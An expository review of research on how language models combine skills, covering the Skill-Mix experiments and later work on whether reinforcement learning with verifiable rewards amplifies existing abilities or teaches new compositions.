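Performance on composite tasks starts to improve late and then catches up quickly. A single skill passes 50% at step 7, five skills at step 20, ten at step 26 and twenty at step 33. Each doubling of the number of skills from five onward adds only six or seven steps, so once a model has learned most of the skills, large combinations follow soon after small ones. Okawa and colleagues infer that enough training would produce an "explosion of capabilities" in a model.

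That inference assumes that the model can coordinate any number of skills, because the formula has no term for the difficulty of combining them. The formula also assumes that the model learns each skill independently and never forgets any.

Another of their experiments shows how this can fail. The researchers chose training pictures in which one value in the instructions appeared only with small triangles. The model then drew small triangles even when the instructions combined that value with a circle. It had learned the properties as a single unit, so it could not recombine them. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix the problem and sometimes erased what the model had learned before.

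The predicted order held only partly for photographs of faces that varied in gender, smiling and hair colour, because one new combination appeared before the model had mastered its training pictures. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. Their formula is most useful for explaining why steady improvement in skills can look like a sudden new ability.

### Chains of skills

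*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) offers a different reason for sudden gains. In this account, a model first learns concepts from texts, picking up a new one when it is the only unfamiliar concept in a text. Concepts then give rise to skills. Two skills are linked if they occur together often enough in the training data and the model already has the more basic skills that both depend on.

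The crucial assumption is that skills can be linked through other skills. If the training data combines search with arithmetic, and arithmetic with prose, the model can also combine search with prose. Under this assumption, the model can do a composite task if a chain of links connects every pair of skills the task needs.

When links are rare, the skills form many small islands. Once the average skill has more than one link, a single large connected part appears and grows quickly. Its share of all skills, g, depends on the average number of links per skill, c:

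g = 1 − e^(−cg)

A skill lies outside the connected part only if none of its links leads there. If skills have c links on average and each link leads there with probability g, the chance that none does is e^(−cg). The equation g = 1 − e^(−cg) has no simple solution, but a guess is easy to check. For c = 1.2, a guess of g = 0.31 gives e^(−0.37) ≈ 0.69, and 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which matches the guess.

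If a task needs k skills chosen at random, the chance that all of them lie in the connected part is g^k. This is a lower bound on the model's chance of success, since the skills for a few tasks may all lie in one of the smaller islands.

| Average links per skill (c) | Share in the connected part (g) | Bound for four skills | Bound for eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0% | 0% |
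| 1.2 | 0.31 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 78% | 61% |

Going from 1.2 links per skill to 2 raises the bound for a four-skill task from about 1% to about 40%. The bound rises because the model has seen more of the skills used together, not because it has learned any of the four in the meantime.

Nearly all the pairs of skills that this theory counts as usable together are connected only through chains of other skills. A graph of 1,000 skills with two links each has 1,000 links, which cover 0.2% of the 499,500 possible pairs. Yet 63% of pairs have both skills in the connected part, so the theory counts them as usable together. A standard estimate for random graphs, ln(1,000)/ln(2), puts the typical chain at about ten links. A model that has seen search and prose each used with arithmetic can plausibly combine the two. It is much less plausible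 that ten such steps work as well as one, but the theory does not distinguish between them.

Nayak and Varshney also use the graph to explain why progress on a benchmark can stall and then resume. Skills come in levels, and advanced skills can link up only after their prerequisites have joined the connected part one level down. If each of two advanced skills has two prerequisites and g is 0.8 at the lower level, all four prerequisites are in place only 41% of the time. Each level therefore has its own jump. A benchmark that draws on basic and very advanced skills but few in between will show a gain, a plateau and another gain. They treat a plateau as a sign that another jump may be coming, but a plateau could equally mean that the model has reached its limit. They illustrate these curves numerically but do not test them on language models.

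### Skill-Mix and GPT-4 in 2023

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, 2023) was the most direct early test of whether language models can combine skills. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 topics that are fairly rare in ordinary text, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked the model for a short text on the topic that showed all k skills. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model could not give each skill its own sentence.

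One question required a text about duelling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which applies a usually true rule to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast. He calls the duel a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He reasons that he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and says only uneven ground could defeat him. The first version was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 shortened it when asked to check.

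A text earned one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. A language model, either GPT-4 or LLaMA-2-70B, graded each text three times, and the majority decided each point. The researchers spot-checked the grades. LLaMA-2 gave higher grades and favoured models from its own family, so the researchers considered GPT-4 the better grader, even though it was grading its own texts. Human graders were not obviously better, since five language researchers who graded the same texts differed from each other about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

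The table shows the share of combinations that earned full marks from the GPT-4 grader. The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

| Skills combined (k) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

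These scores overstate how well the models do in a single attempt, because each model had three attempts at every combination and only the best counted. If the attempts were independent and every combination equally hard, 36% would correspond to about 14% for a single attempt. However, GPT-4's best texts at k = 5 showed 86% of the required skills on average, so a failed text typically lacked only one.

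Models that scored high on other benchmarks did not always combine skills well. Qwen-14B-Chat did better than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on tests of knowledge, coding and school mathematics but worse on Skill-Mix. However, Skill-Mix also uses different skills from those tests, so Qwen's lower score may not be due to a weaker ability to combine skills.

These models are now old, so we can infer little from their scores about how many skills a current model can combine. The scores matter more as the basis for Yu and colleagues' argument that a model can recombine skills in ways that were absent from its training data.

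### Counting combinations the model could not have seen

Nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data, so Yu and colleagues estimated how many combinations it might contain. They used RedPajama, a large public collection of text. After removing the 17 commonest skills, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences, that an average topic appears in at most 0.22%, and that the collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of times that a given set of k skills appears with a given topic is at most

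F = 0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

For k = 5, F is 0.07, so at most about 7% of the possible combinations appear in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points, or about two-fifths of its successes, must have been new combinations. For k = 6, F is 0.001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes must have been new. For k = 4, F is 4.7, and the argument fails because most combinations could have appeared in training.

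The formula assumes that skills occur independently. If some tend to occur together, large combinations are more common than it suggests. A politician's speech, for example, may be full of metaphors, red herrings and loaded questions. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs, because checking larger sets takes too much computation. The argument has little room for error at k = 5. All of GPT-4's successes could have been copies if real combinations were 1.8 times as common as estimated, or if its training data were twice as large as RedPajama. At k = 6, combinations would have to be about 80 times as common as estimated.

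The result at k = 6 is therefore more convincing in principle, but it rests on very few texts. The test used 100 random combinations, and the harsher version kept only those without a common skill. At k = 6, about 32 of the 100 would be expected to remain, so a score of 8% would mean two or three successes.

A new combination can also be similar to ones the model has seen. By the same estimate, a typical set of four skills could appear with a given topic about five times in the collection. A new six-skill text might then add two skills to a familiar set of four, which would put it a short distance from the training data in Okawa and colleagues' terms. The counting argument is good evidence that GPT-4 did more than copy whole combinations, but it doesn't show that the model could join skills it had never seen together in any form.

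### Teaching a model to combine

Skill-Mix tested finished models, so it could not show whether the weaker ones lacked skills or lacked practice in combining them. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, separated these explanations by training small models on Skill-Mix texts. They divided the 101 skills by category into 53 training skills, which were literary and rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills, which included logic, reasoning, common sense and understanding other people's thoughts.

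GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept 13,957 that earned full marks. About 4,000 of them showed a single skill, 6,300 showed two and 3,600 showed three. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, to give the models some training in each. The texts with two or three skills used only the 53 training skills, so this training included the held-out skills only one at a time. The table shows how often each model earned full marks on combinations of held-out skills.

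| Model and training texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, no extra training | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, up to two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, up to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
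| Mistral-7B, single skills only | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, up to two skills | 97% | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, up to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

The most informative part of the experiment is the single-skill training, which almost doubled LLaMA's score on individual skills, from 46% to 87%, but left its score on sets of three almost unchanged at 5%. The AND rule would give 66% for three skills if each worked independently 87% of the time, so knowing the individual skills was clearly not enough. Training on combinations of other skills then raised the score on sets of three to 37%, although the AND rule would give 88% at that point.

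Part of the gap comes from the test, because fitting three skills into two sentences is harder than showing each one separately. But combining skills without doing any of them badly is also a kind of coordination, and the models got better at it with practice. Zhao and colleagues call what the models learned a "meta-skill", meaning that the models acquired the ability to recombine skills.

This ability extended to larger combinations than the models had practised, though not very far. After training on sets of at most three skills, Mistral rose from 1% to 26% on sets of four and from 1% to 13% on sets of five. LLaMA reached only 2% on sets of five. When the test drew on all 101 skills, the scores on sets of five were 4% for Mistral and 6% for LLaMA.

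Training also worked better with texts that combined more skills. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of LLaMA on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, and another on about 10,000 texts with only one or two. The version trained on fewer texts scored higher, with 30% against 17% when combining three skills and 11% against 1% when combining four. This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction that models learn more from skill-rich text, although they were referring to learning to predict text in general.

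Because GPT-4 wrote the training texts and also graded the answers, it might have favored models that sounded like it. The researchers therefore had Claude 3 Opus grade the answers as well. Its marks were higher overall but showed the same improvement. The experiments were too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so it is unclear how much the results would vary. The held-out skills were also language skills, tested in the same short format, so the results do not show that practice at combining metaphors and red herrings would help a model combine search and arithmetic.

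### Joining skills that a model learned separately

In those experiments, one round of training taught both the skills and how to combine them. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, May 2026) tests whether a model can combine new skills that it learned at different times. For each new skill, the study adds 20 invented words to the model's vocabulary, each a list of numbers that the model reads as if it were a word. Training changes only these numbers, not the rest of the model, so learning one skill cannot damage another.

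The researchers first tested the method on strings of digits. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each. Given 4165 and told to sort the digits and then add 1 to each, for example, the model should produce 2567. They left a quarter of the three-operation combinations out of this training. On strings of three digits, the model scored 100% on the combinations it had practised and 96% on those left out. On strings of nine digits, which were longer than any in its training, the scores were 74% and 58%. The gap between practised and unfamiliar combinations therefore grew from 4 percentage points to 16 as the task became harder.

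They then froze the model and taught it two new operations separately. One shifted each digit one place to the right and moved the last digit to the front, and the other marked each digit as odd or even. In each run, they trained the new operation in combination with all but one of the old ones, then tested it with the one left out. Averaged over the operations left out, the model scored 72% on these unfamiliar pairs with the new word for the first operation and 85% with the new word for the second.

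The study also tested LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights, and prompt tuning, which places learned numbers at the start of every prompt. All three methods produced near-perfect results on familiar pairs, but LoRA did worst on unfamiliar ones and prompt tuning came second. A model can therefore master a skill in the combinations it has practised without learning it in a form it can use in others. Testing the skill alone or in familiar combinations would not reveal this.

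Practising the odd-or-even operation in combination with others made it easier to reuse. When the researchers taught it only on its own, it worked with an unfamiliar operation 36% of the time. This rose to 60% after training on combinations of up to two operations and to 85% with up to three, using the same number of examples each time. When the researchers increased each skill's capacity beyond about 20 lists of numbers, familiar combinations still worked but unfamiliar ones got worse, probably because the new words began to memorise their training examples.

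The two new operations also worked in combination, although the model had never practised them together. The new words worked better for this than putting 20 to 200 worked examples in the prompt.

Berthon and colleagues then tested another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, on Skill-Mix. They chose two skills it handled badly, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, and learned a set of new words for each from 300 texts written by GPT-5. No training text combined the two skills. When the prompt contained both sets of words, the model often produced texts that GPT-5 graded as showing both skills. Models trained on only one of the skills, by any of the three methods, learned that skill but not the other.

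The last comparison shows that skills trained separately can work together without joint practice. It does not show that the new words combine skills better than the alternatives would, because it compares two trained skills with one. The test involved only two skills and 50 questions, so it extends the 2023 and 2024 work to a new way of learning skills but not to larger combinations. Berthon and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and note that the training is unstable and needs data labelled by skill.

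### Which assumptions remain untested

None of these experiments tests Arora and Goyal's prediction that dividing the loss by k makes combinations of k skills as easy as single skills were before. Testing it would require measuring the loss of each model in a series, along with its success rate at each combination size. The closest evidence comes from three LLaMA-2 models trained on the same data. Yu and colleagues found that scores dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the other two. This is the direction the theory predicts, but the measure is too coarse to distinguish a doubling from a smaller increase. Skill-Mix also tests writing text, whereas the theory is about understanding it.

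The assumption that skills mix randomly in ordinary text is almost as uncertain. Skill-Mix draws its skill combinations at random, but that doesn't show how writers combine skills in the text that models learn from. The only check of this assumption covered pairs of skills. If skills cluster strongly, Arora and Goyal's guarantee is weaker for combinations of skills from different clusters, and the counting argument overstates how many combinations were new.

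The experiments count against one part of Okawa and colleagues' formula, the assumption that a model can do a composite task once it has learned every component. LLaMA had learned most of the held-out skills individually but still failed on sets of three. A more realistic formula would multiply the chance that the model has all the skills by the chance that it can coordinate them. The second factor would depend on k and on practice, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how it behaves for large k. These experiments combine at most six skills, so they cannot support the assumption that sets of twenty or fifty would work.

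The 2026 study provides some support for Nayak and Varshney's chains, although it did not set out to test them. The two new operations had each appeared with the same old operations but never with each other, which makes a chain of two links, and the model could still combine them. But because there were several old operations, many short chains connected the new ones instead of a single chain. The theory also treats a connected pair as fully usable, whereas unfamiliar pairs in the digit task worked only 72% to 85% of the time. A stricter experiment would teach a model to combine A with B, B with C and so on along a single chain, then measure how well it combines the two ends as the chain gets longer.

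## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or combines old ones

Zhao and colleagues taught small models to combine skills by training them on texts written by GPT-4. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. In mathematics and programming, a computer can determine the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the model has to find the steps itself.

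Reinforcement learning might teach a model that had only ever searched, calculated and written separately to produce a whole market report. But perhaps the model could already produce such a report in 2% of its attempts, and training only made it more consistent. Researchers disagree about which usually happens.

Much of the dispute comes down to how the training works. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

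score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight. It might still learn to solve that problem if practice on easier ones carries over.

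### Success in at least one of k tries

To find out what a model could do before training, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Here k counts attempts, not the skills in a combination. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

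In practice, researchers collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k answers contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B.

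### The case for amplification

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The study compared open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, with up to 32 billion parameters, before and after reward training. The models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in the hardest mathematics sets. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

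In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set they had not used in training.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
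| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the model's first answer on Omni-MATH was correct more than twice as often, but pass@256 had changed by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Five other training algorithms gave similar results, and three of them ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On MATH500, all six ended slightly higher. The short runs therefore show little change in what the model can solve. There is stronger evidence of a loss after 450 steps, when pass@256 on Omni-MATH was down by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

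Two models could have equal scores but solve different problems, so it also matters which problems each one solved. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

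Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones it already tended to produce. This check covered only two problems, but its result fits the rest of the evidence. They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and does not give it new ways of reasoning.

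One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. For AIME24, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working. Among the hardest that remained, the base model produced valid solutions to five of six, not counting an ambiguous case, and the trained model to four.

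The AIME check is too small to rule out lucky guesses as the explanation by itself. But the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate some of the mathematics scores, but they probably don't explain the overall result.

Yue and colleagues considered whether the trained models did worse at large k only because their answers had become less varied. Making the answers more random recovered some of the loss, but the base models stayed ahead. However, a model trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions as training data, beat its base model at every k tested. The limit they found therefore applies to learning from rewards and not to all later training.

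Amplification can still make a system more general, because a model whose success rate on a task rises from 5% to 90% now counts as able to do that task under any threshold between those rates. Yue and colleagues dispute a different claim, that the model learned a solution it could not have produced before. Their benchmarks are not well suited to detecting new solutions, because a base model that already solves 96% of MATH500 in 256 tries has little left to learn there.

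### Learning to nest functions

A better test would use problems that the base model almost never solves, even though it has every skill they require. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a test from 25 small functions that change strings of text. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_15 and func_16, so that a model could not infer from the names what the functions did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts « and » around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 can remove one.

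The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. The model worked through examples with the definitions in view, then trained on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. The researchers then split the functions into two groups. During reinforcement learning, the model practised nested pairs from one group and was rewarded for correct answers. The test used nested functions from the other group, so the model had learned every function in it but had not combined them during reinforcement learning.

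The table compares this model with one rewarded only for single functions. The last column shows the AND rule's prediction if each function worked 90% of the time, which is roughly the best score on single functions.

| Functions nested | Rewards for single functions | Rewards for pairs | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | near 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | near 0% | 15% | 66% |
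| 5 | near 0% | about 5% | 59% |

Practice on single functions was not enough. Practice on pairs helped with unfamiliar pairs and with combinations of three, four and five functions. However, accuracy fell by about half or more with each added function, much faster than the AND rule predicts.

The errors suggest that reward training taught the model to coordinate functions, which exposed weaknesses in the component skills. Before it practised pairs, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems and misread it in over a third. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and its main error was applying a single function wrongly. Some functions also lengthen the string, so the model may apply a function correctly to a short input but fail on a long intermediate result. The steep decline in the table therefore doesn't measure coordination alone.

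The pass@k results support the claim that the model learned something new. On problems with one or two functions, the earlier model caught up when both models had more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On deeper problems, the gap widened as attempts increased. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

The ability also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems. It solved 20% after reward training on single string functions, and 35% after reward training that included pairs of them. On four-number problems, only the model that had practised pairs scored much above zero, at about 6%. A model that had learned to nest string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. Practice in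 combining one set of skills can therefore help a model combine another set, but only if it already has those skills.

When the researchers had the model copy its own correct solutions to the same pairs instead of using rewards, it solved only 15% of unfamiliar pairs and at most 2.6% of three-function problems. But Zhao and colleagues had taught models to combine unfamiliar language skills from examples alone, so rewards are not always necessary. Their examples came from a much stronger model, which may explain the difference. Yue and colleagues also found that solutions from a stronger model could extend what a model can do.

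### Why practising the parts is often not enough

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for solving two kinds of mathematics problem separately, then tested it on problems that required using both skills together, not just one after the other. The training produced large gains on some individual skills, raising accuracy on one kind of polygon problem by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But on most of the combined problems, accuracy rose by only about 6 points or not at all.

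It is difficult to test whether a model can combine skills. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials, and was then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that only looked for real roots would never find it. A failure here may mean that the model could not combine its skills, or that the problem required another skill that neither kind of practice had taught.

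The results varied with how closely the skills were related. The two best pairs improved by 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a similar one, the gain shrank considerably. Replacing both often eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss.

Sun and colleagues rewarded only separate skills, so their outcome does not necessarily contradict that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to combine functions when it was trained only on single ones. Both experiments suggest that rewarding each skill separately does little to teach a model to combine them.

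Programming is a partial exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects and could then combine the skills involved in ways it had not practised. Its explanation is that joining modules in a program takes less invention than merging two lines of mathematical reasoning. Performance remained near zero on simulations with qualitatively new motion. Sun and colleagues similarly found almost no improvement on problems where the practised method failed and the model needed a different one. In one such test, on the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% after training.

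Training on whole tasks seems to improve the component skills more than training on those skills improves performance on whole tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports this asymmetry and recommends that developers prioritize multi-step tasks that a computer can check. For a model that uses tools, this would mean practising a whole workflow, such as searching a database and using the result to update a calendar, as well as each operation alone. The asymmetry makes sense because a model must perform each operation correctly to earn the reward for a workflow, while practising the operations separately never requires it to pass a result from one to the next.

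### Whether the parts have to come first

Practising whole tasks from the start has a different weakness. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that make a model combine facts it has memorised with facts in the prompt. One question asks what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the new editor, but the model has to remember who her business partner is. The researchers invented the people and their biographies so that the model could not have seen the facts in pre-training.

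They first trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples of questions that needed only memory and questions that needed only the prompt, and another on examples of the combined questions. The table shows each version's accuracy on combined questions before any reward training. Each question follows a path of two to five relations, which are links such as "business partner of".

| Practice by example | Familiar paths | New paths of familiar relations | Paths with an unpractised relation |
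|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompt separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained directly on combined questions initially did much better on familiar questions than the model that had learned the skills separately, but slightly worse on the least familiar ones. Reward training on combined questions then greatly improved the separate-skills model but hardly improved the directly trained one. The separate-skills model stayed ahead on paths with an unpractised relation, however the researchers divided the combined questions between examples and rewards. The directly trained model kept a small advantage on familiar paths when most of those questions served as examples. In another comparison, models that had learned only one of the two skills generalised less well after the same reward training.

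Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward training can create new composite skills, but only in a model that has the component skills. Their results support the need for component skills better than they support the creation of new ones. Before reward training, the model with separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, so there were many correct answers for the training to reinforce.

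*Select and Improve* (2026) tests whether component skills are enough without any examples of combining them. It uses arithmetic in a finite field, a number system that wraps around like a clock. In a seven-number system with the rule f(x) = 3x + 2, one problem might be to find f(4), which is 14 and wraps around to 0. An inverse problem might be to find the x for which f(x) = 5, which is 1. The experiment joined several such problems so that later parts depended on earlier results.

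After seeing examples with two parts, the model improved substantially when rewarded on problems with three to five. Without those examples, the same reward training produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no examples of nested functions before its reward training.

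### The same numbers in a different arrangement

The number of skills in a problem does not fully determine how hard it is to combine them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined this in Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree, with the smaller calculations as branches. Given 2, 2, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, a player could write any of these:

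- (2 + 4) × (6 − 2)
- ((6 + 2) + 4) × 2
- 2 × (4 + (6 + 2))

Park and colleagues found that reward training helped models solve arithmetic problems with more numbers than they had practised and use trees of unfamiliar shapes. For example, a tree with four numbers and three operations can be balanced, with two calculations of equal size, or it can build up one long calculation on the left or on the right. Models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. Among trees of the same depth, models remained least reliable on those with the long calculation on the right.

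This may be because a model writes from left to right. In the third solution, it has to write "2 ×" before it has made the 12 that completes the answer. A forecast based only on the number of skills would treat all three solutions as equally hard. The training order matters too, since a model may appear to have stopped progressing when it has learned the balanced combinations but not yet the others.

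### Two measurements before training

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reward training depends on what the base model can already do, and proposes two ways to measure this. Primitive coverage shows whether the model can perform each component skill when the tester tells it which operation to use and supplies any earlier results. It is scored as the success rate on the weakest component. Full-solution support shows whether the model ever completes the whole task by itself, and is scored as pass@k at the largest k the tester can run.

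When both are high, the model is in the amplification regime. It already finds correct solutions, so rewards can make them more frequent. Pass@1 should rise a good deal, while pass@k at large k should change little.

A model in the composition-limited regime can carry out every component of a task but rarely or never completes the whole task. If it occasionally solves the task in training, it may learn from the rewards to combine the components, and pass@k should then rise even at large k. If it never does, it needs other help, such as worked examples, easier problems or rewards for completing part of the task.

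In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one component skill and doesn't find complete solutions. Rewards are unlikely to help until further training supplies the missing skill.

A model can also complete a task while failing a test of its supposed components. This suggests a problem with the test. The model may have used a different method, memorised the answers, or been unable to show the skill in the form the tester requested.

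Qu also proposes a way to find where a model gets stuck. The tester supplies the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often the model finishes it. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts alone but 80% when given the first step, it probably has more trouble choosing how to begin than carrying out the rest.

The experiment that tests these ideas uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, with 10 wrapping around to 0. Applying F and then G to 41658 gives 16584 and then 46584. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and the model earns a reward only if every step is correct.

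Qu used examples to prepare three small models in different ways, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Preparation before rewards | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
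| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly. But before reward training, none solved any new combined problems in 64 attempts, and reward training made no difference for two of the three. With 100 combined examples, all three solved some of these problems and then improved considerably with reward training. Qwen3's pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so the training increased the number of problems it could solve at all. With 300 examples, its pass@64 was already 89% before reward training, and most of the gain was in pass@1, as expected under amplification.

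Gemma appears to be an exception because it reached 48% after learning only the separate operations. Before reward training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. Its pass@64 afterwards was 50%, almost the same as its pass@1. The average over the three training runs does not show whether the trained models solved about half of the problems reliably and the rest never, or whether some runs succeeded and others failed.

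Models gained more from the combined examples when they had already learned both operations. After 100 of these examples, the models that had learned only F still solved no problems, while those that had also learned G solved between 5% and 55% on the first attempt. This is evidence that learning the separate skills first helps, although the models that had learned G had also received more training overall.

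### Which disagreements this settles

The results of Yue and colleagues seem compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that the base models could already solve with enough attempts, so reinforcement learning would be expected to amplify existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on problems with one or two functions. Their evidence for new abilities comes from problems with more deeply nested functions, which the earlier model rarely solved however many attempts it had. In their experiment, rewards amplified a weak ability to combine two functions, and the model then extended that ability to three or more.

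The conflict with *Select and Improve* has a similar explanation. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs before its reward training, so it had successes to learn from. *Select and Improve* began its reward training with problems of three to five parts. If the model without two-part examples never solved one of these, GRPO had no correct answers to strengthen. Confirming this would require a record of that model's successes during training, like the one that explained Gemma's result.

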